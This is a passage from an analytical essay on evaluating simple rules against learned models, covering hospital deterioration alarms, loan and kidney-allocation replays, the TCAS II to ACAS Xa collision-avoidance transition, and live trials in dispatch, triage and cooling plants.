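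The large fall may also have little to do with changing conditions. The 0.954 comes from the patients the network was trained on, whose outcomes it could partly memorise. To separate memorisation from changing conditions, Lukas would have needed to set aside some 2008–2014 patients and test the network on them too. If it had scored 0.77 on them, for example, memorisation would explain 0.184 of the fall and changing conditions only 0.010. Both models also did better in 2017–2019 than in 2015–2016, which is hard to reconcile with a steady decline.

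### The Compression Superiority Test

Lukas also proposes a rule for deciding when to adopt a complex model, called the Compression Superiority Test. It has four steps.

1. Fit a simple, readable model on inputs that experts have chosen.
2. Fit the complex model on the same data.
3. Test both on shifted data, such as records from later years or other hospitals.
4. Adopt the complex model only if it wins by more than a margin δ, and otherwise keep the simple one.

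As a formula, the complex model has to meet this condition:

AUROC of complex model on shifted data − AUROC of simple model on shifted data > δ

This rule makes the simple model the default and puts the burden of proof on the complex one. It is a better standard than the one Lukas used to pick winners because it compares the models' accuracy after the shift, not how far each one's accuracy fell. But the paper never gives δ a value, and the verdict can depend on it. Elsewhere Lukas treats an AUROC difference of 0.05 as clinically significant. The table shows the verdicts for the results above at that margin and at a smaller one. NEWS is not quite the baseline the rule assumes, because it was not fitted to the same data as the models it is compared with.

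| Complex model | Simple baseline | Difference on shifted data | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCARTv5 at Yale | NEWS | +0.066 | adopt | adopt |
| Neural network, intensive care, 2017–2019 | Logistic regression | +0.021 | adopt | keep simple |
| Rothman Index at Yale | NEWS | −0.001 | keep simple | keep simple |
| Transformer, loans, 2015–2016 | Logistic regression | −0.013 or worse | keep simple | keep simple |
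| Epic Deterioration Index at Yale | NEWS | −0.021 | keep simple | keep simple |

An organisation should therefore set δ before it sees the results, as it would a non-inferiority margin. It should probably choose a larger δ where losing a readable system would do more harm.

The paper's broadest claim rests on weaker evidence. Lukas scored 15 fields on how stable they are and reports that the score indicated the better kind of model in 13. But the definition of "better" varied. Lukas counted a neural network's lead of 0.024 in intensive care as a win for the simple model, but a lead of 0.02 in psychiatry as a win for the complex one. The sepsis entry compares a three-item checklist with Epic's first sepsis model, which Lukas describes as deep learning although it was a logistic regression. Lukas calls the exercise exploratory, and it shouldn't carry much weight in a decision about any particular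 system.

### Outcomes that treatment has already changed

Replays have the same bias as shadow running. If staff responded to an alarm and saved the patient, the replay counts the alarm as false.

An invented example shows how this can make two equally good systems look unequal. Suppose 100 patients on a ward that uses NEWS will deteriorate unless staff intervene. NEWS flags 60 of them. A new model, whose alerts staff don't see, also flags 60, including 30 that NEWS flagged. Staff respond to the NEWS alarms and save 20 patients, 10 of whom the model also flagged.

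| | NEWS | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, of the 100 who would deteriorate | 60 | 60 |
| Flagged, of the 80 who still do | 40 | 50 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 50% | 62.5% |

The new model appears to be 12.5 points better only because nobody acted on its alarms. At Yale, staff could see the Epic and Rothman scores, and at four of the seven hospitals rapid response nurses received alerts on their phones, so both scores may have been underrated because staff acted on them. Edelson and colleagues found similar results at hospitals with and without the phone alerts, which is reassuring.

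The number of hidden rescues could be large. *Treatment Recommendations for Clinical Deterioration on the Wards* (Pulick, Carey and colleagues, 2026) used a sample of 3,995 hospital stays with high eCART scores. Physicians read the charts and judged that the patient had deteriorated in 2,480 of these stays (62%). At Yale, only 19–27% of the patients who set off an eCART alarm later died on the ward or moved to intensive care. The hospitals and alarm levels differ, but much of the gap probably consists of patients who became seriously ill and recovered after treatment on the ward.

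Treatment can also leave signs in a patient's record that a model learns to detect. Pulick and colleagues trained models to predict which treatment each patient needed. For antibiotics and three other kinds of treatment, about 75% of the patients who needed the treatment had received it before the high score. The models were mostly a little less accurate on patients who had not yet had the treatment, with the largest drop for anticoagulants. One anticoagulant, heparin, changes the result of a clotting test that the models used as an input, so a model could learn to recognise patients who were already on the drug. If a replay includes those patients, these predictions count as correct, although they would not help a doctor.

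Replays also can't show whether staff would have responded to a new alarm, or whether they already knew the patient was getting worse. Finding out whether acting on the Epic index helps patients, for example, requires live studies.

### Applicants who never got a loan

Loan records have a bigger gap. Lukas's LendingClub data, like the FICO records, leave out everyone the lender turned down.

Suppose a bank's scorecard approved 600 of 1,000 applicants, and a new model would also approve 600, of whom 500 are the same people. The bank has repayment records for the 100 borrowers the new model would have rejected. If 15 of them defaulted, the model would have avoided those defaults, but it would have lent to 100 other people for whom the bank has no repayment records. The model would have reduced total defaults only if fewer than 15 of those people would have defaulted. A larger set of past loans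 wouldn't help, because it would also lack repayment records for applicants the scorecard rejected.

The missing records also put the scorecard at a disadvantage. Lenders have already used it to reject the applicants with the worst scores, so the people left are the hardest to tell apart by score, and the scorecard's AUROC among them is lower than it would be among all applicants. A new model that wasn't used to select them doesn't have the same disadvantage.

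To estimate how rejected applicants would have repaid, a bank can approve a small random sample of the people its scorecard would reject. This is more reliable than assuming they would repay at the same rate as approved applicants with similar files, an assumption that fails if loan officers turned people down for reasons they didn't record. If the bank lent $5,000 each to 200 of these applicants and 20% repaid nothing, it would lose $200,000 before counting interest from the others. A large lender might find that a reasonable price for the information, though the borrowers who default would also be harmed.

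### Past decisions as the answer key

In some replays the outcome is a human decision, and the people who made it may have been wrong. Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026) faced this problem with donated kidneys in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*. Nearly 30% of the kidneys recovered from deceased donors in the United States are never transplanted. Organ procurement organisations offer each kidney to patients in order of priority, and it deteriorates while they wait for someone to accept. The organisations can skip patients in the queue when a kidney looks hard to place, but this is unfair to those patients.

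The researchers trained models to estimate *p*, the chance that someone accepts a kidney within the first 100 offers. They treated skipping the queue unnecessarily as half as bad as leaving a hard-to-place kidney in it. Keeping the kidney in the queue then has an expected cost of 1 − *p*, and skipping the queue costs 0.5*p*. Keeping it is better when

1 − *p* ≤ 0.5*p*, which means *p* ≥ 2/3

One study took readable rules from two tree-based models and used a rule only if its whole 99% confidence interval for *p* lay on one side of 2/3. The rules decided 93.5% of 21,574 test kidneys, and a boosted-tree model decided the rest as a stand-in for a human reviewer. This combination was right 80.2% of the time, compared with 81.5% for boosted trees alone.

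But "right" here means agreeing with what transplant teams did. If surgeons used to refuse a type of kidney that would have worked, a model that corrects their mistake scores lower than one that repeats it. The replay's estimate of the benefit has a similar limit. The rules flagged 70.1% of the better-quality test kidneys that had gone unused, but nobody knows how many of those would have been accepted outside the queue.

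Because the rules were readable, the researchers could look for past mistakes in them. They asked an AI agent to compare 113 of the rules with published medical research. It recommended keeping 62, referring 43 to physicians and considering the opposite decision for eight. Six of the eight concerned acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that raises creatinine in the donor's blood. One of these rules sends kidneys from donors with very high creatinine out of sequence even when the donor's overall risk score is low. Recent research suggests that such kidneys can last as long as others. A physician could review all 113 rules in a few days, but boosted trees have no comparable list to review.

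Pollack and colleagues call the audit exploratory, and no panel of physicians has confirmed its suggestions. They had also told the agent to prioritize rules about creatinine and acute kidney injury, so most of its proposed reversals unsurprisingly involved those rules. The studies the agent relied on followed injured kidneys that surgeons had chosen to transplant. The injured kidneys that surgeons refused have no recorded outcome, like the rejected loan applicants.

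## Simulation and formal proof: aircraft collision avoidance

A replay works only if the records contain enough bad outcomes to count, and airliners hardly ever collide. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) puts the rate for jet transports at about one mid-air collision in 650 million flight hours. Test flights can't confirm a rate that low, so aviation authorities relied mainly on simulated encounters when they considered replacing the rule-based system that warns airline pilots of an imminent collision.

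The current system is TCAS II (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System), which airlines have used widely since the mid-1990s. ACAS Xa is the airliner version of its successor, ACAS X. Both systems track nearby aircraft. If a collision looks likely within the next minute, they give the pilots an instruction, called an advisory, such as "climb" or "level off".

### TCAS II and its reversal rule

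TCAS II assumes that both aircraft will keep their present speed and direction. If they are due to pass too close and too soon, it chooses an advisory in two steps. It first projects a standard climb and a standard descent, allowing five seconds for the pilot to react, and picks the direction that gives more vertical separation. It then picks the mildest instruction in that direction that gives enough separation. In an example from Katz and colleagues, the aircraft need 400 feet of vertical separation. Stopping the climb would not achieve that, but descending at 1,500 feet a minute would, so TCAS II selects that rate rather than 2,500 feet a minute.

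The full logic is much longer, with rules for doubtful sensor readings, for several aircraft at once, and for strengthening, weakening or reversing an advisory. The reversal rules had a serious flaw. EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) describes the typical case. Two aircraft are converging at the same altitude, and TCAS II tells one to descend. A late instruction from air traffic control then sends the other down too. The first aircraft now needs to climb, but version 7.0 of TCAS II often failed to reverse its advisory in time.

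*Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1* (Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar, 2009) reports that European analysts found the flaw in early 2000 by modelling encounters. The flaw probably contributed to a near-collision over Japan in January 2001 that injured people, and to the fatal collision over Überlingen, Germany, in July 2002. Version 7.1 corrected it, and a 2011 EU rule made that version compulsory, more than a decade after the discovery.

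Part of the delay came from the rules themselves. Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013), in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*, report that version 7.1 of TCAS II took nearly six years to develop and validate, although it made only a few changes. Rosenkrans (2014), in *ACAS X*, reports that Michael Castle, an engineer working for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), said few people really understood the code. Anyone can read a single TCAS II rule, but the system was very hard to repair because changing one rule can affect collision risk and alert rates in ways that are hard to predict.

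An average would not have revealed the flaw. The usual safety measure is the risk ratio:

risk ratio = near-collisions with the system ÷ near-collisions without it

A near-collision here means two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Espindle and colleagues ran both versions on 500,000 simulated encounters. When one of the two crews ignored its advisories, the repair lowered the risk ratio only from 9.85% to 9.61%, because the situation it corrects is rare.

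TCAS II also issued too many alerts. More than 80% of them occurred while the aircraft were safely and intentionally separated.

### How ACAS X chooses an advisory

The FAA began formal research on ACAS X in 2009. Engineers describe how aircraft move and how bad each outcome would be, and a computer works out the best advisory, so the engineers no longer write a rule for each situation.

1. Five values describe an encounter: the difference in altitude, each aircraft's vertical speed, the time until the aircraft are too close horizontally, and the advisory already in force.
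2. A probabilistic model gives the chance of each possible situation a moment later. It assumes that the other aircraft may speed up or slow down its climb or descent at random, and that pilots vary in how quickly they react.
3. Engineers assign a cost to each undesirable event. In Castle's example, a near-collision costs 1 and an alert costs 0.01. Reversing or strengthening an advisory costs extra.
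4. The computer applies dynamic programming, which means it starts at the moment of closest approach and works backwards. For every situation and every advisory, it calculates the average total cost, assuming the best choice at each later step.
5. It stores these costs in a table. In flight, the software looks up the current situation once a second and picks the cheapest advisory.

A simplified example, which uses invented probabilities and ignores reversals, shows how working backwards can favour waiting. The other aircraft starts at the same altitude and is equally likely to drift above or below.

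| Situation | Choice | Alert cost | Near-collision cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last step, other aircraft slightly below | No advisory | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Last step, other aircraft slightly below | Climb | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| One step earlier, same altitude | Climb now | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| One step earlier, same altitude | Wait | 0 | 0.03 (cost of the best choice next step) | 0.03 |

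If the other aircraft drifts above instead, descending carries the same penalty of 0.03. The software therefore waits until it is clear which way to go. Katz and colleagues show the same behaviour in a simplified table with three choices. Their table also gives no advisory when a collision is too close for any manoeuvre to prevent, because an alert would only add to the penalty. A person writing rules might well have chosen differently.

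Castle's example of the lookup was simple. In one situation, issuing no alert cost 0.8 and levelling off cost 0.1, so ACAS X chose to level off. Because sensors are imprecise, the software averages over several possible positions. If it gives a 70% chance to a position where levelling off costs 0.1 and a 30% chance to one where it costs 0.3, the cost of levelling off is

0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.16

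The costs are value judgements. With Castle's weights, 100 alerts count as much as one near-collision, so an alert is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of a near-collision by more than one percentage point. Engineers also had to adjust the costs repeatedly, and Holland and colleagues describe nine versions in fifteen months. The first three issued fewer alerts than TCAS II but more of the disruptive ones that send an aircraft up or down, so the team added a cost for advisories that differ sharply from what the aircraft is already doing. *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* notes that the list of costs grew considerably during development. Some of the complexity of the old rules has probably moved into the costs, although the list is still much easier to read than the table computed from it.

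### A computed table, not a trained network

The computer calculates the ACAS Xa table from the motion model and the costs, without fitting the entries to records of past encounters. Trade articles sometimes describe ACAS X as a neural network or as a system that learned from flight data, which is wrong for ACAS Xa. Recorded traffic still influenced the table indirectly, because engineers used it to build test encounters and then changed the costs in response to the results.

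The confusion probably comes from research on shrinking the tables, which take up a lot of memory. Researchers have trained neural networks to approximate the tables in less space. Others then used those networks to develop methods for proving facts about neural networks, for instance that a network always advises climbing when the other aircraft is below and both are flying level. Katz and colleagues describe this work as research. The published standard gives manufacturers code and a lookup table.

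ACAS Xa is therefore not a learned model as defined here, and its success is only indirect evidence about learned models. Like them, it is too large for anyone to read in full. A 2015 development version combined a table of about 700,000 points with another of about 38 million. But engineers can read the assumptions and costs used to compute it, which they usually can't do for a boosted tree or a neural network.

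### The European simulations

EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic management across Europe, compared ACAS Xa with TCAS II version 7.1 for the EU's aviation regulator. It started with 12 million flight hours of radar data from nine countries. Where the data showed that an aircraft had changed course because of a TCAS II advisory, the team removed the effect so that the old system's successes would not distort the comparison, as they can in hospital replays.

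The team then fitted a statistical model to 22,876 encounters and used it to generate nine million new ones, all with a horizontal gap of less than 500 feet. These represent the close encounters expected in about 30 billion flight hours. The team simulated both systems in the same encounters under various conditions, which took three months of cloud computing. They counted alerts mainly in the recorded encounters.

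| Measure | TCAS II 7.1 | ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio, all encounters | 4.9% | 3.7–4.2% |
| Risk ratio, both aircraft equipped but one crew ignores its advisory | 3.9% | 2.1% |
| Risk ratio, both equipped, 5,000–13,500 feet | 0.36% | 0.40–0.46% |
| Advisories in the radar data | 1,624 | 638 |
| Very close recorded encounters with no corrective advisory | 2 of 86 | 13 of 86 |
| Recorded encounters with an unequipped aircraft in which the advisory moved the flight path by over 300 feet | 71 | 99 |

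Where the table gives a range for ACAS Xa, the lower figure applies when the other aircraft broadcasts its satellite position. Overall, ACAS Xa reduced near-collisions by 16–24% and advisories by about 60%. Fewer unnecessary advisories may also make pilots more willing to follow the remaining ones.

ACAS Xa did worse in some situations. Between 5,000 and 13,500 feet, it occasionally caused a near-collision. The team traced this to encounters in which both aircraft were climbing or descending and ACAS Xa instructed one to level off after crossing the other's altitude. They diagnosed the fault by examining individual simulations, even though the table itself is unreadable.

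#### How strict the criteria were

Developers and regulators applied different standards over time. In 2013 Holland and colleagues required ACAS X to equal or beat TCAS II on every measure. In 2015 SESAR, the EU's air traffic research programme, published ten top-priority criteria that it said ACAS Xa must "absolutely" satisfy. One required corrective advisories in at least 95% of very close encounters, but ACAS Xa issued them in 85%. EUROCONTROL recommended accepting ACAS Xa even though it did not fully meet two of the ten criteria.

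EUROCONTROL gave three reasons for this. The 2015 criteria were meant to guide development and did not specifically cover deployment. They also allowed a small loss at some altitudes if the overall gain was substantial. Finally, the missing advisories did not noticeably raise collision risk in the simulations. The last reason is the most convincing, because the 95% criterion counted alerts and the system is meant to prevent collisions. Even so, a limit set in advance offers less protection if assessors can reinterpret it after seeing the results.

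To justify the loss at middle altitudes, EUROCONTROL compared it with the gain when one crew ignores its advisory. The loss is at most 0.1 percentage points and the gain is 1.8, so ACAS Xa comes out ahead if more than about 1 crew in 18 fails to respond:

0.1 ÷ 1.8 ≈ 1/18

Studies of European traffic suggest the real share is higher. But the 1.8-point gain is an average over all altitudes and may differ at the altitudes where the loss occurs.

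### Where the results depend on the simulator

All thirty billion simulated hours come from a model fitted to fewer than 23,000 encounters. More simulation reduces the random error in the comparison but adds no information about how aircraft behave. If pilots or controllers sometimes do something that isn't in the radar data, the model may never generate it, and the simulation could miss very rare failures that result.

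EUROCONTROL's own results show errors in the encounter model. In encounters with unequipped aircraft, ACAS Xa caused 39% more large altitude changes than TCAS II in the radar data, but 31% fewer in the generated encounters. The team advised trusting the radar data. Advisories also fell by 60% in the radar data, compared with about 44% in the generated encounters.

The results also depend on which airspace is simulated. Using US encounters, Holland and colleagues found that an early version of ACAS X had a risk ratio of 1.48%, compared with 3.60% for TCAS II. That is a 59% reduction, far more than the 16–24% in Europe. The versions of ACAS X differed, so the airspace may not explain the whole gap. But Espindle and colleagues found that 60–75% of aircraft in US encounters were flying level, compared with 35–55% in Europe, and level aircraft are easier to avoid.

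The European simulations were also limited to two aircraft at a time, because encounters with three were recorded too rarely to model. The part of ACAS Xa that tracks other aircraft was tested over tens of thousands of flight hours, compared with billions for the part that chooses advisories. Two recent faults in TCAS II equipment arose in tracking, and engineers took more than a year to find and correct them.

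#### Errors in the sensors

*What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* (2023), a study from the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, tested the standard way of allowing for sensor errors. In this method, analysts simulate each encounter once, with exact readings and a pilot who reacts as the international guidelines specify. They add altimeter errors afterwards by calculating the chance that the true vertical gap was under 100 feet. This can miss cases in which a wrong reading would have changed the system's advice.

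The Dutch study instead used Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats each encounter with randomly chosen errors. It ran eight sets of 50,000 invented encounters, 20 times each. The standard method often gave lower estimates of near-collisions, and the gap was consistently larger for ACAS Xa than for TCAS II. EUROCONTROL also added altimeter errors after its simulations, so its results may be somewhat too favourable to ACAS Xa.

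ACAS Xa still did better than TCAS II in the Dutch study. When aircraft changed their vertical speed but did not turn, sensor errors raised near-collisions by about 70% for TCAS II and 120% for ACAS Xa, which left ACAS Xa with 11% fewer than TCAS II. These figures imply that it had about 31% fewer with perfect sensors. In encounters with turns but no change in vertical speed, TCAS II failed to prevent about 1 near-collision in 500, compared with 1 in 20,000 for ACAS Xa. The study used a development version of ACAS Xa and did not try to match real traffic, so its percentages can't simply replace EUROCONTROL's.

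Whether crews responded to advisories mattered much more than which system they used. This is consistent with EUROCONTROL's figures for two aircraft with TCAS II, where the risk ratio was below 0.2% when both crews followed their advisories and 3.9% when one did not. The Dutch study cites European data in which crews ignored or went against 10% of first advisories overall and 27% of those telling them to climb or descend. Training crews to comply might therefore prevent more collisions than replacing TCAS II.

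### Checking the table by proof

Simulation tests only a sample of encounters, whereas a proof can cover every case that meets its assumptions. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues used formal proof to check ACAS X during its development, with funding from the FAA (*Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, 2015).

For each advisory, they first worked out which positions of the other aircraft would not lead to a near-collision. Proof software confirmed that following the advisory is safe when the other aircraft is in one of these positions, provided that both aircraft fly straight, the other keeps a constant vertical speed, and the pilot responds within set limits. They then compared these positions with the table's advice at 648,591,384,375 points.

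With a pilot delay of three seconds, the advice at 97.7% of the points was either safe or impossible to improve. At the other 2.3%, about 15 billion points, the table gave potentially unsafe advice when safer advice was available. In one case, an aircraft was climbing at 3,000 feet a minute towards another that was 1,200 feet above it and descending just as fast. If it had kept climbing, it would have passed about 1,000 feet above the other aircraft. ACAS X's advice was to stop climbing, which put the two on course to pass within 67 feet of each other vertically.

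The researchers traced this fault, found through the proof, mainly to poor estimates of when the aircraft would meet. The developers began improving that part of the system before any airline used it.

The 2.3% counts points in a table regardless of how likely each situation is, so it is not a failure rate. ACAS X would also often correct its advice a few seconds later, which the proof did not take into account. The 97.7% does not show that ACAS X is safe, because some of those points are situations where no advice would help, and the proof assumed perfect sensors and an intruder with no collision avoidance system of its own. The proof also covered only the points stored in the table, although most real situations fall between them and the software has to interpolate. NEWS2 is easier to check because there are no cases between its 12,000 combinations.

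### Flight tests and approval

Developers also tested ACAS Xa in flight, first in 279 scripted encounters over two test campaigns, then with airline pilots across the United States for nine months. These tests revealed problems that simulation had missed or represented badly. The scripted flights led to corrections in the simulation tools, and the nine-month trial led to changes in the tracking software and in the traffic warnings that come before an advisory.

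RTCA, a US standards body, published the ACAS Xa standard in October 2018. In February 2020 the FAA issued instructions to manufacturers for a revised version, and EUROCONTROL recommended that version for Europe in June 2022. The EU rule accepting ACAS Xa followed in 2025, 16 years after the FAA began its research.

ACAS Xa may not be easier to repair than TCAS II. Manufacturers can load a new table without rewriting any rules, but regulators still need evidence that the new table is safe. EUROCONTROL recommended ACAS Xa despite its fault at middle altitudes, and asked for a study of whether engineers could correct the fault without making something else worse. A similar difficulty slowed repairs to TCAS II.

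In 2026 the two systems have to work together, and Katz and colleagues expect TCAS II to stay in use long after ACAS X arrives. When aircraft with different systems meet, one takes the lead and sends the other a message such as "do not climb", so that they don't both climb or both descend. EUROCONTROL found no significant overall difference in risk between such mixed pairs and two aircraft with TCAS II, as long as the other aircraft broadcasts its position. It also recommended monitoring ACAS Xa for as long as it is in service and warning pilots that some very close encounters will produce no advisory. Both systems automatically transmit a report of every advisory, so authorities can check the simulations against these reports.

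## Live trials in hospitals, ambulance dispatch and cooling plants

In the collision-avoidance simulations, whether crews followed an advisory mattered more than which system issued it. Researchers who use replays and simulations have to assume how people will respond. In a live trial, the new system's output reaches the staff or the machinery, and researchers record what happens.

A randomised trial gives the new system to randomly chosen patients, calls or wards, so the groups should otherwise differ only by luck. A regression discontinuity study compares people just above a cut-off, who received the intervention, with people just below it, who did not but are otherwise nearly alike. An alternating on-off design switches one site back and forth between the old and new systems, for example every day.

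### A weak score attached to a useful response

Stanford Hospital tested an intervention built on the Epic Deterioration Index, which had ranked below NEWS in the Yale replay. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) covered 9,938 patients on four general wards from January 2021 to November 2022. The index is a logistic regression on 31 measurements, and the software recalculates it every 15 minutes. When a patient's score reached 65, the nurse and doctor received an alert to meet, go through a checklist of possible causes and consider preventive action, but the alert did not require any particular treatment.

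A patient who peaks at 65.1 is probably no sicker than one who peaks at 64.9. Oldenburg, Moscoe and Bärnighausen (2016), in *Regression Discontinuity for Causal Effect Estimation in Epidemiology*, explain that random measurement error makes it partly a matter of chance which side of a cut-off a person falls on. Gallo and colleagues took the roughly 950 patients whose highest score was within 7 points of the threshold, fitted one line to the outcomes below 65 and another to those above it, and measured the gap between the lines:

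effect = rate at 65 on the upper line − rate at 65 on the lower line

A bad outcome meant a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest. The alert reduced the rate of bad outcomes by an estimated 10.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1). The same analysis found no such drop among patients whose scores staff had not seen, so the result is probably not an artifact of the score.

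The estimate is still fragile, because its interval includes zero if the analysis adds patients more than 9 points from the threshold. Deaths in hospital were 0.4 points lower, but the interval runs from 6.4 lower to 5.6 higher, so it doesn't rule out a real benefit or a real harm. Calling the rapid response team is also a staff decision. A nurse who has just met the doctor has less reason to call, so calls could fall without the patient being any healthier. The estimate also applies only to patients with scores near 65, and staff may already recognise that patients with much higher scores are in trouble.

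In the hospital's own validation at this threshold, about one alert in five was correct, and the alerts caught about one event in five. A score this weak can still help if it gets a nurse and a doctor to discuss a sick patient some hours earlier. But Gallo and colleagues stress that they tested the whole intervention, including the meeting and the checklist. Their result gives other hospitals a reason to copy the response but little reason to prefer a learned score, because NEWS could have triggered the same meeting.

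Simpler triggers have also had encouraging results. *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients* (Subbe, Duller and Bellomo, 2017) covers a British hospital that began sending abnormal vital signs automatically to its rapid response team. Deaths fell from 173 among 2,139 patients to 147 among 2,263. This was a before-and-after comparison, so another change at the hospital could explain the fall. Trials of NEWS also tend to test the score together with other measures. A Belgian trial with 69,656 patients, included in the review *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)*, combined the score with staff training and a standard way of reporting concerns. To isolate the value of the learned score, a hospital could give every ward the same meeting and checklist, and choose at random whether NEWS or the Epic index triggers them.

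### Cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen

An accurate model can also fail to change what people do. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) tested a neural network that analysed emergency calls in Copenhagen and could alert the dispatcher on screen. In live use the model detected 85.0% of cardiac arrests, compared with 77.5% for the dispatchers. It had detected 84.1% in past recordings, so the earlier test had given a close estimate of its live sensitivity.

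For 16 months, a computer randomly showed or hid the model's alerts. The main analysis covered 654 confirmed cardiac arrests, all of which the model had flagged. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of those with a visible alert and 90.5% of those without one, a difference that was not statistically significant. The alert appeared about 20 seconds before dispatchers recognised the arrest, but they were no faster with it.

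Dispatchers had some reason to ignore the tool's alerts, since more than 80% were false. According to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, the tool also didn't explain its alerts, and explanations might have helped dispatchers pick out the true ones. If they had followed every alert, they would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, or about 28 for each extra arrest recognised.

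The trial was also too small to settle the matter. Blomberg and colleagues planned it to detect a gain of 10 percentage points. Dispatchers already recognised 90.5% of these arrests, so following every alert could have added at most 9.5 points. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 7, so a worthwhile benefit remains possible. Live use did reveal a fault that a replay would have missed, because the servers were too small and downtime kept the model from processing a quarter of the calls.

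### Choosing who gets the next ambulance in Sweden

Nurses at the dispatch centres in Uppsala and Västmanland question callers using a rule-based system that sets each patient's priority. Sometimes several low-priority patients are waiting when one ambulance becomes free. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, randomised these situations. In roughly half of them, the dispatcher saw which patient a boosted-tree model rated as most at risk, and in the rest, the dispatcher chose as usual.

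The researchers counted a choice as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient with the highest NEWS2 score, calculated from the first vital signs taken afterwards. Dispatchers chose correctly in 68.3% of 660 situations with the model and 62.5% of 585 without it. Random choices would have been correct in 55.7%. The model added about one correct choice for every 17 situations, close to what a simulation on pilot data had predicted.

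The result only just reached significance (*p* = 0.047). Some vital signs were missing, and Spangler and colleagues report that changing the random numbers used to fill them in could make the result non-significant. They planned to include 1,500 situations but stopped at 1,245 because the study had to go into a doctoral thesis. Dispatchers may also have tried to get round the randomisation. In 350 cases they started a new comparison before sending an ambulance, and 200 of those had first been assigned to the group without advice.

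Dispatchers sent the ambulance to the patient the model chose 80.9% of the time. The task may explain why this tool had more influence than the one in Copenhagen. The Swedish dispatchers had to choose a patient anyway, and the tool offered a quick answer, whereas the Danish alert interrupted a call and was usually wrong. The median time from comparing patients to sending an ambulance was 96 seconds with the model's advice and 202 seconds without it, though the researchers had not planned that analysis.

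The trial supports adding the model to the rule-based system but provides no evidence for removing the rules. Of the model's 2,367 inputs, 861 are answers that nurses record in that system, so the model could not work in its current form without those answers. The trial also excluded high-priority patients, for whom a wrong choice could do the most harm.

### Triage in emergency departments

Few studies have compared a learned triage tool directly with a written protocol. A 2025 review, *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments*, found only six studies of how AI triage affects care, the smallest with 146 patients.

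A newer study, *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026), divided 18,000 patients at an Istanbul hospital equally between an AI tool called Infermedica and two written protocols, the Emergency Severity Index and the Manchester Triage System. The study is hard to believe. It reports that the odds of dying in the department were 61% lower with Infermedica than with the Manchester system, and that the average wait was 15 minutes instead of 35.

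A hospital shouldn't change its triage on the evidence in this paper. It describes its study as both randomised and observational. It sorts patients by their condition on arrival, using a definition supposedly the same for every group, and puts 20.0% of the Manchester patients in the worst category but only 9.9% of the Infermedica patients. Proper randomisation of 6,000 patients to each group would have made the two shares almost equal. The paper also gives satisfaction scores for all 18,000 patients, although only 12,800 answered the survey, and ethics approval came seven months after data collection ended.

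The Mayo Clinic in Arizona used machine learning to design a checklist that staff can read and apply without running a model. HealthDay's *Protocol IDs Patients Who Can Be Treated While Seated in the ED* (2026) describes how researchers built a model to predict which patients would need a bed, then used its scores to work out a policy for treating the others in chairs. Staff apply the checklist using information they already collect at triage, according to INFORMS's *Simple Triage Protocol Cuts ER Wait Times Without Adding Beds or Staff* (2026). In a 13-week trial with 11,015 patients, the average stay fell by 11 minutes, or 4.2%, and return visits within 72 hours did not increase, as Healthcare Innovation's *Study* reports. This was another before-and-after comparison, and the researchers did not test whether running the model live would have saved more time.

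### Reinforcement learning in cooling plants

Trials are much easier in a cooling plant, because a meter records the result every few minutes and engineers can change controllers overnight. Large buildings often cool their air with chilled water from a central plant. Most plants follow a Sequence of Operations, written rules for when to turn on each machine and what temperatures and flows to aim for.

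Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, describe a learned controller that DeepMind and Google tested with Trane, a company that supplies building control systems. Every five minutes it went through these steps:

1. It generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings, all of which satisfied 59 written limits on what the controller could do.
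2. Ten neural networks predicted the energy use of each combination over the next 15 minutes, along with the sensor readings that had limits of their own.
3. The software discarded any combination likely to break one of 24 written limits on those readings.
4. It usually picked the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, with a penalty if the ten networks disagreed. About 5% of the time it tried a promising but less certain one, to learn from the result.

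For an upper limit, a combination passed step 3 only if

average prediction + spread of the ten predictions ≤ limit

Suppose the limit on water temperature is 45°F and the networks predict 44.2°F on average. If their predictions have a spread of 0.5°F, the average plus the spread is 44.7°F and the combination passes, but a spread of 1.0°F raises the total to 45.2°F and the software rejects the combination.

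The learned controller and the written sequence ran the plant on alternate days for three months. The researchers excluded the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. The learned controller used 9% less energy on a university campus and 13% less in a complex with shops, flats and a clinic, while comfort was about the same.

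Engineers had tuned the written sequence before the trials, so this was a fairer test than many of the research comparisons with poorly tuned baselines. The learned controller saved most in cool weather with low demand, and the trials ran as the seasons changed, so savings over a full year could be smaller. The engineers also corrected software during the trials, so the results cover more than one version of the system.

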